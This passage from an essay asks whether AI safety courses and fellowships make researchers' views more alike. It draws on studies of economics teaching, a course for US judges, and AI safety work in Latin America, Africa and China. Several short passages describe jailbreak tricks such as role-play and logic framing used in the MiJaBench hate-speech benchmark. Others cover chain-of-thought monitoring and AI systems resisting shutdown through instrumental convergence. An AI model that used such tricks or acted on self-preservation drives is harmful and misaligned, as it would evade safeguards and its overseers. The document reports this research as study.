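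Suppose 60 per cent of those offered a place then give the hub answer to some question, compared with 54 per cent of those refused. The six-point gap understates the course's effect on people who took it. If 54 per cent of those offered a place finished the course, and 14 per cent of those refused worked through the free materials on their own, the lottery changed whether people completed the course for only 40 per cent of applicants. Dividing 6 by 0.40 gives an effect of 15 points on those people, assuming that starting the course without finishing it has no effect.

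A lottery would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect a six-point gap reliably. That is too many for any fellowship, but BlueDot Impact trained 3,500 people in 2024.

Organisers who don't want to turn people away at random could accept everyone and draw lots for the starting month. Those still waiting would serve as the comparison group until they started. This design can measure only short-term effects, because the comparison group soon takes the course too.

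Fellowships are unlikely to hold lotteries for places that mentors care about. The alternative, which Thomas-Walters suggested for studying careers, is to compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. This works best when one score decides who gets in. At MATS, mentors make the final choice, and between two applicants with the same score they may favour the one who already agrees with them. The comparison also measures the effect only on borderline applicants, who may be easier or harder to persuade than the strongest ones.

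All these designs need answers from rejected applicants, who have little reason to help. If those who reply are mostly the ones still devoted to AI safety, the rejected group's views will look closer to hub views than they are, and the programme's effect will look too small. Paying people to answer would probably reduce this problem.

A lottery would show that a course changed people's minds, but not why. To find out why, organisers could give half the class an argument under a famous researcher's name and the other half the same argument without a name. A larger shift in the first group would be a sign of deference. Organisers could also ask some questions both aloud and by secret ballot, to see how many people agreed only in public.

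### Economics students

Economists have for decades asked a similar question about their own teaching. Much of their theory assumes that people act in their own interest, and some economists suspect that students who learn it become more selfish.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play the prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator got $3 and left the other with nothing, so defecting earned a player more whatever the other did. Over 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4 per cent of the time and other students 38.8 per cent. After allowing for sex, year of study and the version of the game, the gap was still about 17 percentage points.

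Most of the difference between economics majors and others disappeared when players could first promise each other to cooperate, even though nobody could enforce the promises. Economics majors then defected 28.6 per cent of the time and others 25.9 per cent. When players could get to know each other for up to 10 or 30 minutes but couldn't make promises, economics majors defected 71.8 per cent of the time and others 47.3 per cent.

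The game alone can't show whether studying economics made people selfish or attracted people who already were. Frank and colleagues therefore compared students in different years, using the versions of the game without promises. Among students not majoring in economics, those in their first two years defected in 53.7 per cent of choices, compared with 40.2 per cent for those in their last two. Among economics majors, the figures were 73.7 and 70.0 per cent. This is consistent with students usually becoming more cooperative during their degree, and economics teaching holding that change back. But the older and younger students were different people, and some of the more cooperative economics majors might have switched to another subject.

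Frank and colleagues also surveyed students in two introductory economics classes, with an astronomy class for comparison. In September and again in December, the students answered questions about honesty, such as whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100. The economics class whose teacher emphasised game theory shifted most towards dishonest answers. The other economics class, taught by a specialist in Maoist China, shifted less, and the astronomy class shifted least. This pattern is consistent with teaching having an effect, but the students had picked their own classes and the questions were hypothetical. Frank and colleagues called their evidence about training "clearly less compelling" than their evidence that economists behave differently.

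A much larger study reached the opposite conclusion. Every semester, the University of Zurich asked its students whether they wanted to add a few francs to their fees for two funds, one for students in need and one for foreign students. In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, Frey and Meier (2003) examined 96,783 of these decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters. Economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent for other students. A gap already existed among new students, who had to decide before their first lecture. Of those studying economics, 68.0 per cent gave, compared with 72.8 per cent of the others.

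Frey and Meier followed the same students over time and found that an extra semester of economics had no statistically significant effect on giving. Comparing different students at each stage of the degree could mislead, because many fail the exam between the first stage and the main stage, so those who remain aren't a fair sample of those who started. Economics students gave 67 per cent of the time in the first stage and 56 per cent in the main stage, while other students stayed at about 70 per cent. The economics students' low initial generosity came almost entirely from those who went on to specialise in business.

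This is strong evidence of selection, but it does not rule out some effect of teaching. The comparison over time relied on the 7,129 students who had changed their decision at least once. A rough calculation from the published estimate gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of eight semesters of economics that runs from nearly halving the odds of a donation to raising them by about a third.

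Organisers should also be careful with what people report about themselves. In an anonymous online survey of the same students, 73 per cent of respondents said they gave to the funds, while the records showed that about 68 per cent of students did. Some respondents may have lied, or generous students may have been more likely to answer.

The two studies also measured different things. Frey and Meier pointed out that economics students may treat a laboratory game as a test and play the answer they learned in class, without behaving that way elsewhere. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) made a similar objection to Frank and colleagues in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*. Yezer and colleagues left envelopes of money in classrooms and concluded from how many were returned that economics students were, if anything, less selfish than others. Applicants who rank AI risks on the MATS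 application form may likewise give the answer they have learned rather than the one they believe.

Teaching had no clear effect on donations in Zurich, but short lessons can change behaviour immediately. *The Rapid Evolution of Homo Economicus* (2016) describes a laboratory experiment that assigned brief economics lessons at random, which rules out selection, and found more self-interested play afterwards. Frey and Meier mention a Canadian experiment that measured behaviour outside the laboratory. Students heard a 10-to-12-minute talk on the theory that voting isn't worth an individual's trouble, and their turnout in a national election fell by seven percentage points.

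### A course for American judges

We might expect experienced professionals to be harder to influence than students, who are young and graded by their teachers. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) studied a two-week economics course that trained almost half of US federal judges between 1976 and 1999. Business and conservative foundations paid for much of it, and the judges and their families stayed free at a beachside hotel.

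Ash and colleagues couldn't randomize attendance, but when a judge attended was partly a matter of luck. The organisers invited all federal judges, usually had more applicants than places, and admitted applicants in the order they applied. In their 2024 manuscript, Ash and colleagues compared changes in a judge's decisions after the course with changes over the same period among judges who attended in other years. They left out judges who never attended because those judges' decisions had already been following a different trend. Since courts largely assign cases at random, judges couldn't simply have moved to cases that suited their new ideas.

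The data covered about 200,000 appeal cases and about a million criminal sentences. After the course, judges used more economic language in their written opinions, ruled more often against agencies that regulate labour and the environment, and gave harsher criminal sentences.

The result on sentencing is the most surprising, because criminal law was not a main subject of the course. The judges may have applied a general idea, that higher penalties deter crime, to cases their teachers had said little about. Similarly, an AI safety course focused on loss of control might also change what its students think about publishing models openly, and an organiser who asked only about syllabus topics would miss that change.

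Federal judges serve for life, so career incentives probably explain little of the change. The judges also couldn't expect the organisers to be watching when they sentenced someone a year later. The most likely causes are therefore learning and deference, which are hard to tell apart here. The judges said they had learned to weigh costs and benefits, but they may have been deferring to their lecturers, who included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, then two of the most famous economists alive.

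The organisers invited both liberal and conservative lecturers, but one regular instructor observed that the liberals got uncontroversial topics, such as supply and demand, while the conservatives did the more forceful teaching. A course can include lecturers or assigned authors from both sides without students hearing both sides of the disputes that matter.

One weakness of the study is that judges may have applied when their opinions were already shifting, although the queue for places makes this less likely. It also captures only short-run effects, because the judges in the comparison group took the course too. When Ash and colleagues added judges who never attended, the results on regulation and sentencing held, but the one on economic language disappeared, perhaps because other judges were learning the same language elsewhere.

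A 2017 draft by Ash and colleagues put the increase in sentences at 20 per cent, or ten months, after the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion. It also reported that judges who worked alongside graduates of the course began to use more economic language. These are early figures, and the 2024 manuscript relies mainly on a different measure of severity, whether the defendant went to prison. But if ideas do spread to colleagues, a fellow who returns to her local group could change the views of people there who never applied, and comparing fellows with those people would understate the fellowship's effect.

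### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

AI safety programmes have published little comparable evidence, and none of those in Thomas-Walters's audit had published comparison groups. But one survey links what AI experts know about AI safety ideas to how worried they are, and it includes a small randomized experiment.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. He asked, among other things, how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal.

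Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. The better people knew the term, the less likely they were to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. The contrast was larger for a related term, "scalable oversight". Of those who knew it, 15 per cent thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

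Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, which would mean the link reflects learning. People who have thought about why a system might resist being switched off may well lose confidence in the off switch. But in his data the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning itself, so a sceptic could just as easily conclude that concern comes from not knowing how the systems work.

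Selection would produce the same link even if nobody changed their mind. Someone who already fears AI is more likely to read about it and so learn the vocabulary. Field's recruitment probably adds to this effect. He ran the survey as a fellow at ERA in Cambridge, and most of the safety researchers in his sample were other ERA fellows, who had chosen to work on AI safety and been selected by ERA.

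There were also very few safety researchers, apparently seven, judging by their reported averages. Their mean agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics. If their knowledge of instrumental convergence was also two points higher than everyone else's on the five-step scale, they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.16. Most of the link could then reflect a difference between safety researchers and other people. Repeating the calculation without them would be an easy way to check.

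People could also have adopted a framing along with the word. To understand instrumental convergence, a reader has to picture an AI system as an agent with its own goals, and she may keep picturing it that way without ever asking whether this fits the systems people actually build. Field found two clusters of opinion, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent, and those who knew the safety vocabulary leaned towards the second. When he describes a gap in "AI safety literacy", he assumes that the vocabulary is knowledge, whereas someone who thinks it is a mistake to picture AI as an agent would call it a doctrine.

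Although most of his participants barely knew the term, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. This suggests that people can reach the conclusion without the vocabulary. Many of those who agreed must have reached it in some other way, perhaps through science fiction or their own reasoning.

In Field's experiment, participants each read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a vivid account of the near future. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

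Field takes this as a sign that experts' views are settled and hard to shift, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so it could reliably detect only a large effect, of more than 0.8 standard deviations. The readings also took at most five minutes, whereas the judges had two weeks of classes and a MATS fellow has a summer with a mentor.

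## Research from outside the hubs that differs, and where its authors came from

Researchers can differ in the problems they choose and how they frame them, as well as in what they believe. We can check whether work published outside the hubs differs from the hubs' work in these ways, and whether the researchers who differ entered the field by another route.

A Brazilian researcher's 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum maps AI safety work in Latin America and divides it into three approaches. Some people fit in by joining northern laboratories, think tanks and fellowships. Others build separate projects, such as LatamGPT, an open language model whose Chilean coordinators wanted the region to have its own model. A third group reshapes northern ideas for local use. The researcher prefers this approach and calls it *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, after the Brazilian modernists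 of the 1920s, who wanted to digest foreign culture instead of copying or refusing it.

If the sceptic is right, people who take the usual entry route should mostly fit in, wherever they live. But people can also fit in because they reached the same view on their own. One reader who had weighed the options for people starting out in Chile replied that most of the best opportunities really were in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union.

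The map covers only work related to catastrophic risk. Its author deliberately left out the much larger Latin American debate about bias, surveillance, jobs and dependence on foreign technology. This makes the region look more like the hubs than it would if the map included everyone there who wants AI to do less harm.

### Buenos Aires

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) is a local group run mainly by volunteers, with close ties to the usual entry route. In their funding appeal, *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, the organisers report that they have run eight BlueDot cohorts and helped 20 members into outside fellowships and training programmes, including SPAR, ARENA and ML4Good. The group also started AISAR, a six-month scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires, with six people in 2025 and 15 planned for the next round.

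Several of the papers that BAISH lists are on standard hub topics. One is about monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. A monitor can read this reasoning for signs of a harmful plan, but this works only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The authors therefore looked for ways to measure how faithful and complete it is.

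Other work is on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. Researchers hope the judge will spot a lie more easily when an opponent points it out. Geoffrey Irving, who doubted that the field was a monoculture, was one of the researchers who first proposed the method. One member's master's thesis tests it on images of handwritten digits. Another BAISH paper is on a different form of scalable oversight, which combines several AI judges to approximate human preferences.

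None of this research would be unusual in Berkeley, though some of it criticizes ideas from the hubs. Luca De Leo, one of BAISH's founders, and five co-authors found four ways to get around a proposed moratorium on superintelligence. But they also suggested ten amendments to make the moratorium work, so they shared its aim.

BAISH's *Our Team* page shows that both founders now help run programs that bring people into AI safety. Eitan Sprejer and De Leo both lead groups in BlueDot's AGI Strategy course, and Sprejer has also assisted at ML4Good camps and taught a course from the Center for AI Safety. It is less clear what first brought them into the field. De Leo has been involved since 2016, five years before BlueDot's first reading group, so a BlueDot course can't have recruited him. For most of the other members, the page gives only a name.

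### A benchmark from Goiás

The map's main example of reshaping is MiJaBench, a set of test prompts from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) asked in *Safety Is Not Universal* whether a model that refuses to write hateful text about one minority will also refuse to write it about another.

They began with 2,000 hateful statements about each group, taken from existing English and Portuguese datasets. A language model rewrote each statement as a prompt, adding a setting, such as history or science fiction, and one of four tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. One trick gives the model a fictional role to play, and another presents the hateful claim as an exercise in logic. This produced 43,961 prompts about 16 groups, 13 covered in English and nine in Portuguese.

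Brito and colleagues ran the prompts on 14 models and measured the defence rate, the share of prompts that a model refused or otherwise answered safely. Three AI judges classified each answer by majority vote. The vote matched the human label on 90.5 per cent of the 2,112 answers that people had also labelled.

Within a single model, the defence rate varied by up to 42 per cent depending on the target. In English, the models' average defence rate was 12.3 points above the overall mean for attacks on Black people and 8.1 points below it for attacks on disabled people. In Portuguese, the figures were 4.9 points above and 4.1 points below. The ranking was similar in both languages, but the gap between the two groups was 20 points in English and nine in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that models learn whom to protect mainly from American debates in English. They also warn that the source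 datasets differ, which makes the two languages harder to compare.

Defence rates varied more between groups in larger models. Among the Qwen models, the average rate rose from 2 per cent in the smallest to 16 per cent in the largest, while the standard deviation between groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 points. Some of the increase in spread is arithmetic, because when a model refuses almost nothing, no group can be far above or below the average. But the standard deviation also grew relative to the average, from about a fifth of it to nearly two fifths.

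Brito and colleagues then trained a small model to refuse more of these attacks, leaving out every example about Native Americans. Its defence rate for that group still rose from 32 to 73 per cent. They take this as evidence that the model had learned a general idea of harm. They didn't test it on harmless prompts, though, so it may have learned to refuse more of everything.

The authors seem to have come to safety through language research. At least three of the five previously worked on *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), a dataset for detecting hate speech in Portuguese. In their acknowledgements, the authors thank a Brazilian public programme for funding a project on digital humans rather than AI safety. Nothing in their published work suggests that any of them took a BlueDot course, but the papers don't include biographies, so one of them may have.

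This contrast fits the homogenization argument, since the group that teaches the standard course studies standard topics and the group from elsewhere asks a different question. But two cases are weak evidence, particularly when the groups also differ in discipline, funding, institution and working language. The map's author also picked MiJaBench because it was distinctive, and other Brazilian language researchers may be doing work much like that done in California.

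Living outside the hubs may not explain why the Goiás group differed either. Researchers in AI ethics, many of them American, have long asked which groups a system treats worse. A language laboratory in Chicago could have designed a similar test, although it would have been less likely to use Portuguese and discover that the gaps shrink in that language. Brito and colleagues also took most of their methods from the international literature. If AI judges make the same mistakes about what counts as hateful, those mistakes could affect both MiJaBench and a London evaluation.

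### Nairobi

The ILINA Program in Kenya has built something like an African version of the entry route. In 2024 it advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum for students and recent graduates from across Africa to attend a 12-week seminar, in Nairobi or online. Fellows would then spend about three months on a research project with a mentor. Earlier participants had gone on to programmes such as the GovAI research fellowship.

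ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, has strong ties to the hubs. He studied law at Strathmore in Nairobi and at Harvard, and is a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to *Cecil Abungu*, a profile from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). He had also been a fellow at LawAI. Others trained closer to home, such as Gathoni Ireri, who took a psychology degree at a university in Kenya, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*.

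The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* gives applicants an article from the American news site Vox and a reading list on AI governance to explain the risks. One of its suggested research questions is how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk from AI. This is a good example for the sceptic, because a fellow who took up that question would learn a concern common in the hubs and then work out how to spread it.

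The ILINA Program's later work focuses more on local conditions. *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven areas, three of them specifically about Africa or the Global South. The others, such as AI agents and whistleblower protection, could also appear on a list from Oxford.

The best test is *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by ILINA researchers. Ireri and colleagues accept that the most important evaluations are those for severe harm from the most capable models, but they object to how companies define such harm. OpenAI and Anthropic count economic damage as catastrophic when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A country that produces $100 billion a year could lose a full year's output and stay below that threshold. They propose a threshold of 5 per cent of a country's GDP, which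 for this country would be $5 billion.

The threshold affects which dangers people test for, so this does more than apply hub work in another setting. For instance, Ireri and colleagues describe AI-written disinformation that spreads by radio and text message to people who have no way to check it. An evaluator who looked only at what users see on a screen could easily miss that.

Many hub researchers care most about misalignment, where an AI system itself is the source of danger. Ireri and colleagues looked for something distinctively African about it and found nothing. Their argument, which seems broadly right, is that developers everywhere use the same training methods and kinds of model, so a system that learns to exploit a badly chosen target will do so in Lagos as in London. African languages and conditions may expose such a fault sooner, but they don't create a new kind of fault.

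Other African researchers start from different assumptions. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) disputes the assumption that countries already agree on what safety is. She works at Research ICT Africa, whose three-month fellowship has four places for people who hold or are studying for a doctorate at a southern African university (*RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows*, 2026). The fellows help develop the organisation's framework for "Just AI". They and ILINA's fellows may learn quite different ideas of what the problem is, even if they live in the same region.

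*Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, a 2025 Brookings panel, shows a similar split. Grace Chege of ILINA defined AI safety as preventing societal harm from frontier systems. Jam Kraprayoon, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, spoke about advanced AI helping criminal networks in Southeast Asia. Craig Ramlal, a lecturer in the Caribbean, wanted the term to include control over local data and job losses in tourism and call centres. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a master's student in Australia, called the AI safety movement "a form of technological theology" and talked about data centres' use of water and power.

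The two speakers from organisations that specialise in AI risk were closest to hub views, and the two based at universities were furthest from them. With so few people, this could be chance. If it isn't, either selection or convergence could explain it.

### China

China has its own universities, AI companies and state laboratories, so its researchers have less need for courses or fellowships run from abroad. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, tracks their work. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), one of its surveys, found an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over half a year. Eleven key groups produced a substantial portion of them.

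A reader of LessWrong would recognize the topics, which include making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. In early 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* covered Chinese papers on "superalignment", a word OpenAI had made popular for controlling AI systems far more capable than people.

This overlap could come from how the papers were collected, since a search for papers on frontier safety will find people who work on it and may miss Chinese researchers who study something else. It still shows that people can take up hub topics without following the usual entry route, perhaps because they read the same papers or because their models have similar faults. There seem to be no figures on how many of these researchers took a foreign course or spent time in a hub.

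Chinese institutions differ more in how they frame and rank the risks. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes a testing platform run by CAICT, a think tank inside the industry ministry. The platform checks models' answers for gender bias and violence, but also for "public order and morality". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. *AI Safety in China #20* covers a scholar at Tongji University who wanted to treat existential risk from AI as a matter of national security.

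These differences of priority are real, and they may be changing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a September 2026 headline that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. It is hard to know how much of this reflects researchers' own opinions. The director of Shanghai AI Lab chairs the state standards group described in *AI Safety in China #26*, and a vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. People in that position may have reasons to keep some views to themselves, just as a MATS fellow who needs a reference might.

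### Ways round the usual route

A university doctorate is probably the most important alternative, because it gives someone several years in another research tradition. A programme reported in The Standard's *Kenya among countries picked for artificial intelligence research* funds doctorates in AI at African universities. A student there would learn what her supervisor thinks is important, perhaps crop disease or speech recognition, and might later bring that knowledge to AI safety. But universities have fashions too, and student demand has already drawn some academics into mechanistic interpretability.

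National AI safety institutes could also recruit people directly from government or industry. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an institute for the whole continent and reports that Kenya was the only African member of the international network of such institutes in 2025. An institute that followed this plan would differ from the British one. The plan starts from human rights, according to the University of Cape Town's summary, and its concerns include job losses in outsourcing and environmental harm from data centres.

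Other proposals stay closer to the original. ACTS's *UK-Kenya AI Challenge Fund* reports that a 2024 visit to Britain by Kenyan policymakers ended with a recommendation for a Kenyan institute "modelled on the UK approach". In Latin America, the map shows no government with a working institute. Two Brazilian organisations have proposed one that would advise a country that uses frontier models but doesn't build them. China's self-described counterpart, an association of existing institutions, started in February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

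Open research grants let an established scientist start on safety without a course or a mentor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, chose one set of projects from over 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the University of Toronto, for a study of how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents, and Morgan State University in Maryland, for one on AI and cybersecurity. Applicants don't need to share the views of anyone in Berkeley, but they must propose work the fund will pay for.

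Holding a fellowship outside the hubs may change little if the mentors still come from them. AI Safety South Africa held one in Cape Town in 2026 for ten people, about 1% of applicants. Their mentors came from Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of Toronto and similar institutions, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. By contrast, AISAR's first grant was for pairing students with established researchers at their own university. A local mentor, such as a computer scientist in Buenos Aires who has spent her career on software verification, may suggest projects that researchers in London would not.

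### Who pays

Latin America's two best-known programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. The map's author attributes this to the field having few senior people and no permanent institutions. ILINA alumni had taken part in the AI Futures Fellowship, and Abungu advised it, according to CSER's *Cecil Abungu*. Its closure therefore removed a place where Africans and Latin Americans could train without going to a hub.

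Most of the money for safety work in the region comes from abroad, and from funders close to effective altruism. The map's author estimates that Coefficient Giving has provided about $800,000 in a handful of grants. Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico have national science councils that fund AI research, but the author found none with an AI safety programme. FTX's collapse ended plans for outreach across the region. Dependence on foreign funders also makes local universities wary of looking subordinate to someone else's project.

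Funding alone could make research topics more alike, because funders select projects by their own preferences, just as mentors select applicants. If a funder accepts half of the proposals on standard hub topics and a tenth of those on local ones, the ratio of hub projects to local ones will be five times as high among funded projects as among proposals. If some of the rejected groups switch to hub topics the following year, that ratio will rise further.

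BAISH's accounts show a more direct effect. Its appeal lists four grants totalling $60,500, including $15,000 from BlueDot for in-person courses, which the organisers used to run BlueDot's course. They also say that the terms of their funding prevented them from paying salaries, so they could afford more teaching but not the senior staff who might develop a research programme of their own. A 2026 research weekend in Bogotá drew 179 applicants and cost only $104 per participant. Its organiser concludes in *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* that the real limit was organisers' time. The organiser also describes steering newcomers towards BlueDot courses and hopes to build something like BAISH.

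The cost of research can also make researchers dependent on AI companies. Ireri and colleagues estimate that the hardware to run the largest open models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more. They suggest that African evaluators apply for computing grants from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models they might be testing. These grants would make the work possible, but an evaluator who needs another one next year may hesitate to publish a damaging result.

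Domestic funding also affects what researchers study. A Brazilian who wants to study loss of control may find only foreign funders, while one who works on Portuguese can apply at home. This could explain much of the difference between Buenos Aires and Goiás, even if researchers in both places hold the same beliefs. However, the Goiás group's grant was for digital humans, and its members still produced a study of hate speech. Funders who don't check topics closely may therefore get more varied research than those who deliberately fund variety.

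Funders could test how much their own preferences matter by giving half of the local groups they support money tied to an approved topic and the other half the same amount with no conditions. Two years later, they could compare what the groups had chosen to study. If the unrestricted groups still chose chain-of-thought monitoring and debate, the grant conditions would not be the reason.
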